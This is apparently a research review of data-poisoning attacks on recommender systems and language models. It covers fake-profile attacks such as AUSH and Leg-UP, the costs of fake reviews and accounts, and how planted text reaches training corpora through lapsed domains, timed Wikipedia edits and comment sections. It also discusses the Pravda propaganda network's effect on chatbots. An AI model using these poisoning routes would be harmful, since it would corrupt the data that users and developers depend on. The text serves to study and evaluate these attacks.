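A generative adversarial network trains two neural networks against each other, a generator that produces fakes and a discriminator that classifies examples as real or fake. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea in an attack called AUSH. The attack takes a genuine profile as a template, keeps a sample of its ratings, and uses the generator to add ratings for a few selected items. It then gives the target item the top rating.

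With 50 fake profiles on MovieLens 100K, AUSH reached a hit ratio of 18.5% against a matrix factorisation model, compared with 17.9% for the average attack, which Lam and Riedl had tested 16 years earlier. The gap was wider against a neural version of matrix factorisation, at 17.0% to 11.1%. On a small dataset of Amazon car products, however, the hand-designed segment attack got the target into about twice as many lists as AUSH did. The case for AUSH therefore depends largely on how closely its profiles resemble real ones.

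Unlike AUSH, its successor Leg-UP calculates how its fake profiles will affect a recommender. In *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained the generator to raise the target item's position in a surrogate model's predictions. They compared eight attacks on seven datasets and six models, using 50 fake profiles each time. Leg-UP had the highest hit ratio in 30 of the 42 combinations of dataset and model. The segment attack had the highest in eight and was among the best two in 28, while the method of Tang and colleagues had the highest in only two. The comparison with Tang's method may be unfair, because Lin and colleagues backpropagated through only one training step, whereas the original backpropagated through a tenth of the steps.

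Whether Leg-UP works at all can depend on the choice of surrogate. In an attack on an autoencoder trained on Amazon ratings of tools and home-improvement products, the hit ratio was 0.4% with one surrogate and 100% with another. Lin and colleagues conclude that changing the surrogate usually makes little difference, and most of their results support this. But an attacker who can't test against the real system can't know which case applies.

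With reinforcement learning, an attacker doesn't need a surrogate model. The attacker's program submits fake profiles, observes what the real system recommends, and adjusts the next batch. PoisonRec, which Song and colleagues published in 2020, is the best-known example. Lin and colleagues object that PoisonRec needs regular feedback from the victim, which they consider impractical for most systems. Failed trials would also use up accounts.

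### An attack with one profile

Huang and Li (2023), in *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems*, studied how much an attacker could achieve with a single fake profile. Their program, SUI-Attack, treats ratings as links between users and items, and chooses which items the fake user should link to. Most candidates are items that genuine raters of the target item have also rated. The fake user may rate up to 50 items, about seven times as many as the average user in the car-products dataset.

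The experiments covered three small datasets and seven models. In 16 of the 21 combinations, one fake profile achieved at least half the hit ratio of the best attack with 50 profiles. The share of users' top-50 lists that included the target item ranged from 0.7% to 63.6%, and both extremes came from the tools dataset.

The paper doesn't give the hit ratios before the attack, which makes these figures less impressive. On the tools dataset, SUI-Attack reached 48.1% against one neural network, but a single profile from the random attack reached 30.1%, and the least effective of the seven single-profile attacks reached 16.3%. The model may already have recommended the targets to many users. The experiment makes it plausible that one well-chosen profile can matter on a small site, but it doesn't show how much of the final hit ratio that profile caused.

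### Sparse datasets and well-informed attackers

The table gives one result for each of the attacks since 2020. The second column, calculated from the datasets' published sizes, shows how little genuine data an average item had.

| Attack | Dataset (genuine ratings per item) | Fakes | Ratings per fake | Model attacked | Users shown the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Yelp (20) | 58 | 21 | Matrix factorisation | 22.6%, top 10 |
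| Surrogate with fuller gradient | Gowalla (38 visits) | 131 | No fixed limit | Item-based | 25.5%, top 50, any of five targets |
| AUSH | MovieLens 100K (59) | 50 | 94 | Matrix factorisation | 18.5%, top 10 |
| Leg-UP | MovieLens 100K (59) | 50 | 90 | Matrix factorisation | 24.6%, top 10 |
| SUI-Attack | Amazon tools (3) | 1 | Up to 50 | Autoencoder | 63.6%, top 50 |

On Yelp, 58 fake profiles would make up about three-quarters of an average item's raters. On the tools dataset, the 50 fake profiles of a Leg-UP attack would outnumber the genuine raters by 15 to 1. High hit ratios under these conditions are weak evidence about products with thousands of reviews. The popular Gowalla venues are a better guide to such products, and the attack less than doubled the hit ratio there.

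The comparisons are also weak. None of the six papers compares its attack with the popular or probe attack, the hand-designed methods that did many times better than the average attack against the user-based method. Those two might do poorly against matrix factorisation, but without a test, the advantage of computed profiles over the best hand-made ones is unknown.

All six papers also assume that the attacker has some or all of the platform's data. Lin and colleagues defend this by arguing that many sites publish their users' ratings. But working systems rely more on behaviour such as clicks and purchases, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, and sites rarely publish that data. Someone attacking a language model can at least download Common Crawl, though rarely the developer's final training mix. But any surrogate model the attacker could afford to train would be far smaller than a frontier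 model, and the recommender studies did not test whether attacks transfer across such a difference in size.

### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders use a language model. The operator typically fine-tunes a pretrained model on the platform's own data, then gives it a user's history as text or as codes that stand for items, and the model generates a recommendation. Attacks on these systems exploit the platform's data or the text that the model reads while recommending, and do not alter the original pretraining.

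Research on poisoning newer kinds of recommender is growing quickly. *VENOMREC* (2026) targets recommenders that combine text with other kinds of data, and *AlignPoison* (2026) targets those that generate items directly. *AlignPoison* cites both Tang and colleagues and the study by Souly and colleagues on backdoors in language models, so research on recommender attacks has begun to draw on research on language models.

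Sellers usually write their own product descriptions, so they can attack a recommender through item text without creating fake accounts. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that reword a description to promote or demote an item. If the model takes the description as input when it makes a recommendation, the new wording takes effect without retraining, and the attack is not strictly data poisoning. Another survey, *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), reports that text written to fool one model can also fool others, and that existing defences have had limited success against poisoning. It describes this research as preliminary.

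Fake profiles can also include written reviews. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that poor writing had largely undermined earlier attempts. Its attack uses an AI model to write the reviews, and it outperformed previous methods on several datasets when the attacker did not know the victim model. Language models make varied text easy to produce, which matters for any poisoning attack that uses text. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that detection rules based on known attack patterns often miss material that language models produce.

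*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) offers the most direct comparison of text edits with fake profiles. On three datasets, two standard methods of altering item text did little by themselves to promote the target item. Adding fake profiles from the random or bandwagon attack brought modest, inconsistent gains, while adding profiles computed with a surrogate model worked best on all three datasets. Computed profiles were therefore still useful against recommenders built on language models. Researchers had developed both editing methods to make text classifiers err, so descriptions written to persuade shoppers might do better alone.

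## What fake accounts and reviews cost, and how well they work on real platforms

Researchers usually measure an attack on a recommender by the number of fake profiles, which leaves out what the attacker pays for them and gains from them. In *Attacking Recommender Systems*, Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre (2007) measured an attack's size by the number of inserted ratings and compared the cost of inserting them with the attacker's financial gain. They concluded that outside attackers could make a profit.

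At its simplest, the comparison is:

*profit* = *extra sales* × *profit per sale* − *ratings inserted* × *cost per rating*

Extra sales probably level off as an attack grows, since the first 25 fakes had most of the effect in Lam and Riedl's experiment. Every rating still adds to the cost, so an attacker gains from adding ratings only until the next one costs more than it earns. That point depends on what a site requires of people who want to leave a rating.

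### The price of a five-star review

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) calculates what a fake review costs a seller on Amazon. Sellers recruited shoppers to buy the product, give it five stars and collect a refund. If the product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, the seller pays $27.37 to cover the refund, sales tax and a payment fee. Amazon keeps an 8% commission and passes on $23, so the seller loses $4.37 on the payments. Adding the $15 product brings the cost of the review to $19.37. An ordinary sale earns the seller $8, so the review pays for itself if it leads to at least 2.4 extra sales.

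The general formula for the break-even number of sales is:

*Q* = (1 − *λ* + *τ* + *F* + *c*) / (*λ* − *c*)

Here *λ* is the seller's margin as a share of the price, *τ* is the sales tax rate, *F* is the payment fee and *c* is Amazon's commission. The price cancels out. If the same $25 product cost $20 to make, a review would have to bring in 8.1 extra sales to break even, so fake reviews are most profitable for goods with a high markup. About 15% of the products also came with a cash payment to the reviewer, averaging $6.24. A payment of that size would raise the first product's break-even point from 2.4 sales to 3.2.

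This calculation leaves out the risk of punishment and doesn't predict how many sales a review will bring. But it helps explain why sellers in this market would rarely buy bad reviews for their rivals. A seller would have to pay full price for the rival's product, and the customers driven away might buy from a third seller. In laboratory experiments, however, push and nuke attacks cost the same.

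### The price of an account

Fake accounts are much cheaper than purchased reviews. Most platforms text a code to anyone opening an account, and vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell the use of phone numbers that can receive it. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of these prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), written for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, gives prices for ready-made accounts on seven social media platforms.

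| What the buyer gets | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verification in the United States, average across platforms | $0.26 | University of Cambridge |
| The same in the United Kingdom | $0.10 | University of Cambridge |
| The same in Japan | $4.93 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone verification for Amazon, worldwide average | $0.12 | University of Cambridge |
| Ready-made social media account | €0.008 to €0.715, depending on the platform | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |
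| Five-star Amazon review of the $25 product above | $19.37 | Calculated from He and colleagues |

List prices can mislead because many of the accounts don't work. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. At 21%, a buyer needs nearly five attempts per account on average. Much of the difference came from the kind of phone number, since many platforms now block virtual ones. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, which are banks of SIM cards.

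The review in the table costs about 160 times as much as phone verification for an Amazon account, because the seller is paying for a real US customer who has an established account and a review history, and who buys the product. The price of an account is therefore a poor guide to how much it costs to buy influence.

### What purchased reviews did for sellers

Much research on fake reviews has to infer which reviews are fake, sometimes by relying on a platform's own filter, which biases the sample toward fakes that are easy to catch. *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Aiolli, Conti and colleagues, 2022) suggests how large this bias can be. On a MovieLens dataset, simple statistical checks flagged at least 84% of the fake profiles from four standard attacks, but no more than 10% of those that copied real users' ratings. Someone who studied only the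 flagged profiles would conclude that attackers rarely copy real users.

He et al. avoided this problem by observing the purchases. Research assistants joined Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers, and they identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. The team then tracked each product's reviews, ratings, search position and sales rank on Amazon. When the team first saw sellers recruiting, the median product had already been on sale for five months and had 45 reviews, and the average rating was 4.4 stars. Almost none of the products came from well-known brands, though such companies may buy reviews through more private channels.

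After recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. The average rating in those reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, then started to fall after about two weeks. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results and mostly stayed there, even two months after recruiting stopped.

Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20, but this is weak evidence that the reviews attracted customers. Reviews nearly doubled from around six a week, an increase of five or six, and each fake reviewer had to buy the product. Those purchases alone could account for the extra sales. Many sellers were also cutting their prices and buying more advertising.

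Better evidence comes from mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. He et al. found 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting reviewers around that time. These sellers presumably paid for purchases as other recruiting sellers did, but their products gained few reviews. He et al. compared these products with others whose sellers had recruited at different times, matched on age, ratings and number of reviews. The other products' sales rank number fell by 31% relative to the 74 (a lower number means higher sales). He et al. report an effect of 45.5%, but their coefficient of −0.375 on a logarithmic scale corresponds to 31%.

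The purge coincided with the start of the pandemic in the United States, when people's shopping changed abruptly. The analysis accounts for changes that affected all products equally, and the effect disappeared when the team moved the assumed date of the purge four weeks earlier or later. The result still depends on a small comparison group. A profit is plausible, but the team measured sales rank rather than revenue.

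The gains didn't last after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. Sales fell, average ratings dropped below their level at the start of the campaign, and the share of one-star reviews rose. For products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after it ended. He and colleagues conclude that most sellers were using fake reviews to sell poor products rather than to help good new ones get noticed.

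### How much platforms remove

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products. This is not a detection rate, because the total includes genuine reviews and leaves out fakes that Amazon blocked before they appeared. The deletions seem well targeted, since the deleted reviews had a higher average rating than the others (4.65 stars against 4.24) and more photos. But they came late, as half of the deleted reviews had been up for more than 53 days, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less.

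Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues measured removals more directly by buying fake engagement for their own posts, so they knew all of it was fake. Between September and November 2025, they bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for 126 non-political posts and traced the activity to 30,011 accounts. They report a cost of €252 but give the same total for a separate test with paid advertisements, so the exact cost is uncertain.

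Five weeks after the purchase, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in the 2024 test. That average weights the seven platforms equally, and their removal rates ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on VKontakte, a Russian social network. Reporting accounts helped little, as no platform removed more than a quarter of those the team reported.

Removing an account did not always remove its engagement. VKontakte still displayed about 70% of the purchased engagement after four weeks, and Bluesky still displayed all of it despite removing 55% of the accounts. A recommender would have the same problem if its operator banned fake users but kept their ratings.

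Platforms' own figures are too incomplete to compare. According to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, Meta reports how many fake accounts it removes from Facebook but gives no equivalent figure for Instagram, and X's latest report covered 2024. TikTok published the most detail and was the only company to respond when the team asked to discuss the results. Even complete removal totals would not show how many fakes a platform had missed, so a rise in removals could mean better detection or more fakes.

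Legal cases are also a poor measure of how common the practice is. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case over paid Amazon reviews of a weight-loss supplement in February 2019, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into misleading reviews in May 2020. Facebook periodically deleted the recruiting groups that He and colleagues were watching, but new ones soon appeared. In 2020 the team still found about 23 active groups on an average day, each with around 16,000 members.

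### Attacks on the recommendation algorithm

A purchased review can raise sales by persuading the shoppers who read it, without changing any recommendation. The improved search positions suggest that Amazon's software responded to the campaigns, but it may have responded to the extra sales as well as the reviews. The Amazon study therefore provides only indirect evidence about shilling, although it is good evidence about a market in fake reviews.

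Documented attacks on a working recommendation algorithm are rare. Moosleitner, Specht and Zangerle (2021), in *Co-rating Attacks on Recommendation Algorithms*, describe one that the British news site The Register reported in December 2002. A group of people repeatedly viewed two unrelated books on Amazon so that Amazon would list the second as "also viewed" by people who had viewed the first. Nobody knows how many people took part or how many views they needed.

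Moosleitner and colleagues tried to measure this kind of effort in a simulation by adding pairs of ratings, one pair at a time, for a film with a single genuine rating. Against a method that groups users and films into clusters, a few pairs lifted the film to the top of the average ranking, but against two forms of matrix factorisation, 100 pairs never got it into the top ten. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the data, as in many of the computed attacks.

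### Two tests without inside knowledge

Two teams have tested what an attacker could do with only the information on a site's public pages, and they reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

Aiolli and colleagues simulated a crawler, a program that moves from page to page collecting ratings. They stopped it after it had visited 0.5% of the user and item pages, then used the collected ratings to build and add fake profiles equal in number to 5% of the genuine users. The target was a fairly popular item on a site using a nearest-neighbour method. The attacks worked on FilmTrust, a small dataset with 1,507 users and 2,071 films, but failed on BookCrossing, which has a similar number of users and over eight times as many items, and on all the larger datasets. Predicted ratings rose by about one point, usually too little to get the target into the top ten.

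In a separate experiment, the crawler recovered up to 65% of a user's or item's nearest neighbours on a mid-size dataset and up to 90% on a small one. But the fake profiles made no use of the recovered neighbourhoods. Four of the five attacks required only average ratings or a list of popular items, and the fifth copied whole profiles. The experiments therefore show that crawled data didn't make standard attacks work on large sites, but they leave open whether knowing a user's neighbours could help an attacker.

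In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained a surrogate model on a site's recommendations instead of its ratings, then used it to calculate what the fake users should do. On live websites, the surrogate reproduced 97% of the top-ten recommendations for Airbnb listings in Manhattan. On Amazon, it reproduced between 50% and 75%, depending on the length of the list, although the 50,000 items collected were only about 0.014% of the whole catalogue.

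The team then attacked nine kinds of recommender. Against an item-based method, a calculated attack with fake users equal to 5% of the genuine ones gave the target items 39% to 46% of all top-ten places on three datasets. A random attack of the same size gave them 3% to 9%. With 0.1% fake users, the calculated attack gave them 4% to 6%.

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as practical for social websites. They tested the surrogate on live sites, but for ethical reasons they ran the attacks with fake users only on stored datasets, using systems they had built themselves. Nobody has tested the surrogate and the fake users together on a working platform, where moderators and automated defences could remove the fake users.

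The teams' results may differ because their attackers collected different data. Recommendations directly show what a system has learned, whereas an attacker who has only ratings must guess how the system uses them. Zhang and colleagues also collected far more data, with 100,000 sequences of recommendations for each stored dataset. On live sites they limited themselves to four requests a minute, a rate at which 100,000 requests would take more than 17 days. They also calculated each fake user's behaviour, while Aiolli and colleagues used standard attacks. Neither team varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

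Both teams set the number of fakes as a percentage of genuine users, so a larger platform requires more of them. On a site with 100 million users, even 0.1% means 100,000 fake accounts. At $0.12 per phone verification, they would cost about $12,000 if every verification worked and the site banned none of them. In the attack on sites that record clicks or purchases, each fake user performs 50 actions. These cost little if the algorithm counts clicks, but if it counts only purchases, the attacker has to make five million of them. At $25 each, they would cost $125 million, minus whatever the attacker recovered by reselling the goods.

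## How planted text gets into a training corpus

A fake rating enters a recommender's data as soon as the site accepts it. Text planted for a language model must pass through more steps before it enters the training corpus, and different people control each step.

The website's owner controls the first step, which is publishing the text. To publish on another person's site, an attacker needs one that accepts text from strangers, and its owner can require an account, limit how often people post, or delete a post later. An attacker who runs their own site avoids those checks but still depends on a hosting company, which can shut the site down.

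A crawler then has to collect the page while the text is still there. The crawler's operator chooses which pages to visit and how often. Site owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to skip certain pages, but crawlers can ignore it. Common Crawl has collected more than 300 billion pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), but none that require a login, so it misses much of social media. Many of the cheap social media accounts on sale would therefore not help an attacker get text into this archive.

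The developer of the language model controls the rest of the process. Its software extracts plain text from each page's code, and its filters then drop most pages for reasons unrelated to poisoning. An attacker can't change these programs, but if the developer has published them, as Ai2 has, the attacker can see how they treat a text before posting it.

### Lapsed domains and encyclopedia snapshots

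Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that altering large public datasets was practical. They described two attacks and measured how well each would work, without carrying out either on real data.

The first attack targets datasets that store web addresses rather than the content found there. LAION-400M and COYO-700M, two collections used to train image models, contain captions and addresses for hundreds of millions of images. Each developer downloads the images separately, sometimes from a list that is years old. By then some of the domain names have lapsed, and whoever buys one can put a different image at the old address.

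At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images at roughly a seventh of a cent each. A budget of $1,000 would have covered at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of COYO-700M. The COYO-700M figure was already that high on the day the dataset was released, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to compile the list.

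Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets to find out whether anyone still downloaded the datasets. They logged requests without returning any images, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The only match belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements, so they found no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

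This attack matters less for language models. Text corpora such as FineWeb, a widely used public collection, store the text itself, so a new domain owner can't change the stored copy.

The second attack does affect text. Developers usually collect Wikipedia from the regular snapshots it publishes, not from the live site. Volunteers undo much vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever text an article contained when it was copied. Using 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues found that they could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour. About 32% of the edits that volunteers reversed had stayed up for more than an hour.

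From these measurements they estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. They also described this as the share of articles an attacker could poison, but added that bans and editing limits would probably prevent anyone from reaching it, so the figure is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets through. Most of the 35 other language editions they examined were easier to poison than English, with estimates ranging from 0.95% to 25.3% and a median of 8.2%.

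### What dataset maintainers changed

For the image lists, Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A developer's software can then discard any image that no longer matches its hash. Six of the datasets now publish these hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added optional hash checking to the most popular download tool, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests they logged.

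Adoption of hash checks is still incomplete. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes, and the maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional. Strict checking also rejects harmless images, because files often change for reasons such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files, so the check would have discarded more than 60% of those still online.

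For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. They calculated that this would protect 89.5% of articles from a randomly timed edit, assuming the attacker doesn't use extra accounts to restore the edit after a volunteer removes it. They also suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

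Neither kind of fix works for Common Crawl, because it has no trusted original to compare a page with and no moderators who review changes across the web.

### From a comment section to a corpus

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and Carlini and colleagues did not follow planted text through a developer's filters. Graf and colleagues followed comments posted on ordinary websites through such filters. They sampled 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them.

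To avoid harming real sites, they edited stored copies of the pages and posted nothing on the live web. They replaced genuine comments with planted ones that averaged 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3. They also posted test comments on websites hosted on their own computers to confirm that such text appears in a page's code and survives extraction. The last column of the table applies their percentages to 100,000 crawled pages.

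| Step | Share that gets through | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

Together, the three filtering steps let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them. The inclusion probability is therefore 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13%.

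The content of the planted comments made little difference to whether they survived filtering. Pages with their genuine comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues did not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. They also had an AI model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. Both results make sense if survival depends mainly on the rest of the page, since the filters score whole documents and a short comment is a small part of most of them.

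Automated advertising failed as a way to get planted text into Common Crawl, even though it places advertisements chosen by outside companies on many sites without the owners approving each one. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's copies of 330,567 pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them.

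They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the slots filled, but usually inside a separate frame that browser security keeps apart from the page's own text. Only 5.6% of slots contained readable text in the page itself, and none of that text came from advertisers. It consisted of automatic topic suggestions and stray code.

### How far to trust the 0.13%

In a larger count from the same crawl, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, had a form that was open to people without an account. If we count only those pages and assume they pass extraction and filtering at the same rate as the others, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03%. Even an open form may have a spam filter or a moderator that the page's code doesn't reveal. Graf and colleagues acknowledge this, and because they simulated the posting, they could not measure how many comments real sites would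 have accepted and kept until the next crawl.

The test also covered only one pipeline. Other developers use different filters, and the largest laboratories run their own crawlers, which may visit different pages.

Duplicate removal is probably stricter in practice than it was in this test, where a filter for duplicate documents had no effect on whether planted text survived. When Ai2 built Dolma 3, deduplication removed three-quarters of the documents that had passed the rule-based filters. A sample from one crawl contains few of the copies that accumulate over 104 crawls. Ai2 also removed passages that recurred across documents, which could catch the same comment posted on many sites.

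The 0.13% figure is too low in one respect, though. It is the probability for a page chosen at random, so it counts every page without comments as a failed attempt, even though a person would not try to comment there. For a page with comments, the same measurements give about 4%, if the site accepts the post. Any estimate of how many attempts an attacker needs has to specify whether pages without comments count as attempts.

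Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison assumes that an attacker reaches every page with comments in the crawl. Also, the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which the filters discard, whereas Wikipedia's share is of the finished corpus. The comparison gives a sense of how much of the web is open to outside text, but it is weak evidence of what one attacker could achieve.

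### The Pravda network and the NewsGuard audit

No one has publicly traced a real comment campaign into a commercial model. The best-documented attempt to influence chatbots through published text uses its operators' own websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, reports that in February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 sites spreading pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. The network, now usually called Pravda, mostly translates and republishes material from other pro-Kremlin sources, and it published about 3.6 million articles in 2024.

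In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of how ten leading chatbots handled false claims from a Moscow-based network. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reported that 33.5% of answers repeated the false claim, 48.2% correctly identified it as disinformation, and 18.2% were inconclusive. In the audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) concluded that the network's purpose was to influence AI models rather than human readers.

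A planted article can affect a chatbot's answer in two ways. The model may have learned from the article during training, which requires the article to pass through the whole route described above. Or the chatbot may search the web while preparing its answer and add the articles it finds to the model's input. In that case, the article only needs to appear in the results for that question and doesn't need to be in any training corpus. The operator can also block the site immediately, whereas removing something a model has learned may require retraining the model.

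In their audit, Sadeghi and Blachez did not separate text that chatbots retrieve from text in their training data. They wrote about both search results and web crawlers, and described the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. Some news coverage reported this as contamination of training data, as in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

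Most of those answers more likely came from search than from training data. Common Crawl held only 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024, a few months before the audit appeared. Developers' own crawlers may have collected more, and the network publishes in many languages, but a model available in early 2025 was probably trained on little of this material.

### Data voids

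Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues later interpreted such answers differently in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). "LLM grooming" means flooding the web with text in the hope that language models will absorb it. A data void is a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search turns up whatever else exists. Researchers first used the term "data void" for search engines.

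Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in April 2025. They wrote 13 questions based on false claims from the network and asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, producing 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. The network's sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of these used them to support the claim. Most of the others rejected the claim or warned that it was unverified, though a third of them presented the sites as one side of conflicting reports.

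Nearly all the questions that led to these citations were narrow. Of the 34 citations, 14 came in response to questions taken from NewsGuard and 20 to questions the researchers had modelled on obscure stories found only on Pravda sites. Questions about widely debunked claims produced almost none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions, and conclude that the chatbots cited the network because they found little else.

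They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that repeated it. The last criticism seems to conflict with The Decoder's breakdown, which lists debunking separately. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the full set of questions and answers.

The low overall figures partly reflect which chatbots and questions the researchers chose. Copilot gave nearly all the answers that cited the network, and up to a third of its 104 answers did. Alyukov and colleagues say that their study is preliminary and that 416 answers to 13 questions can't support broad conclusions. They tested public chatbots connected to search engines, so their results, like NewsGuard's, are mostly about search.

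Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also both contribute. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets voids, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the topic. But an operator who publishes millions of articles doesn't need to know where the voids are, since some of the articles will fall into them anyway. Lam and Riedl's fake profiles likewise gave the biggest boost to films that few people had rated.

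Low-quality sites can also gain influence when more trusted sites cite them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the network's sites appeared as sources in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts.

### Propaganda in training data

The first public evidence on training came in April 2026 from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Those pages are a tiny part of the archive. About one in eighty documents collected for Dolma 3 reached the final mix, and at that rate only about 500 of the pages would end up in training.

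Some developers exclude the network's sites entirely. *TildeOpen LLM*, for example, removed them from its pretraining data, along with other sites under European Union sanctions.

DFRLab also tried to find out what a model had learned. It gave the opening of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta that had no post-training, and checked whether the model continued it word for word. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab had to use older propaganda. The results varied by source:

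| Source | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, on alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| A site run by the Russian campaign Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Archived, but without the text | No |
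| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, linked to Glassbridge sites | Archived with the text | Yes, almost word for word |

Common Crawl stored the Glassbridge articles as empty pages because their text loads through scripts, which is also why it missed the advertisements. For Doppelgänger, DFRLab takes the negative result as a sign that being in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee inclusion in training data. That is true in general, but this test can't establish it, because models mainly reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data. Llama could have trained on the site's pages without being able to reproduce them.

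DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT result shows that a state outlet's text reached a major model, but not that the text changed the model's answers to ordinary questions. DFRLab also cites the 250-document threshold, which applies to backdoors, not persuasion.

Stronger evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (2026). Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl, for long matches with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

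Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had copied the rest, so a developer who blocked all of those known sites would still have trained on most of this text.

Waight and colleagues also tested commercial models with 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. Given the first ten words, the models completed the phrase between 3% and 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the corpus, so they had probably seen the material in training. In a separate experiment, further training on such articles made a small open model more favourable to the Chinese government. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on commercial models has so far been an unintentional by-product of media that the state produces for human readers. Their study is still the best available evidence that a well-resourced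 publisher can get large amounts of text into training corpora without access to the developers.

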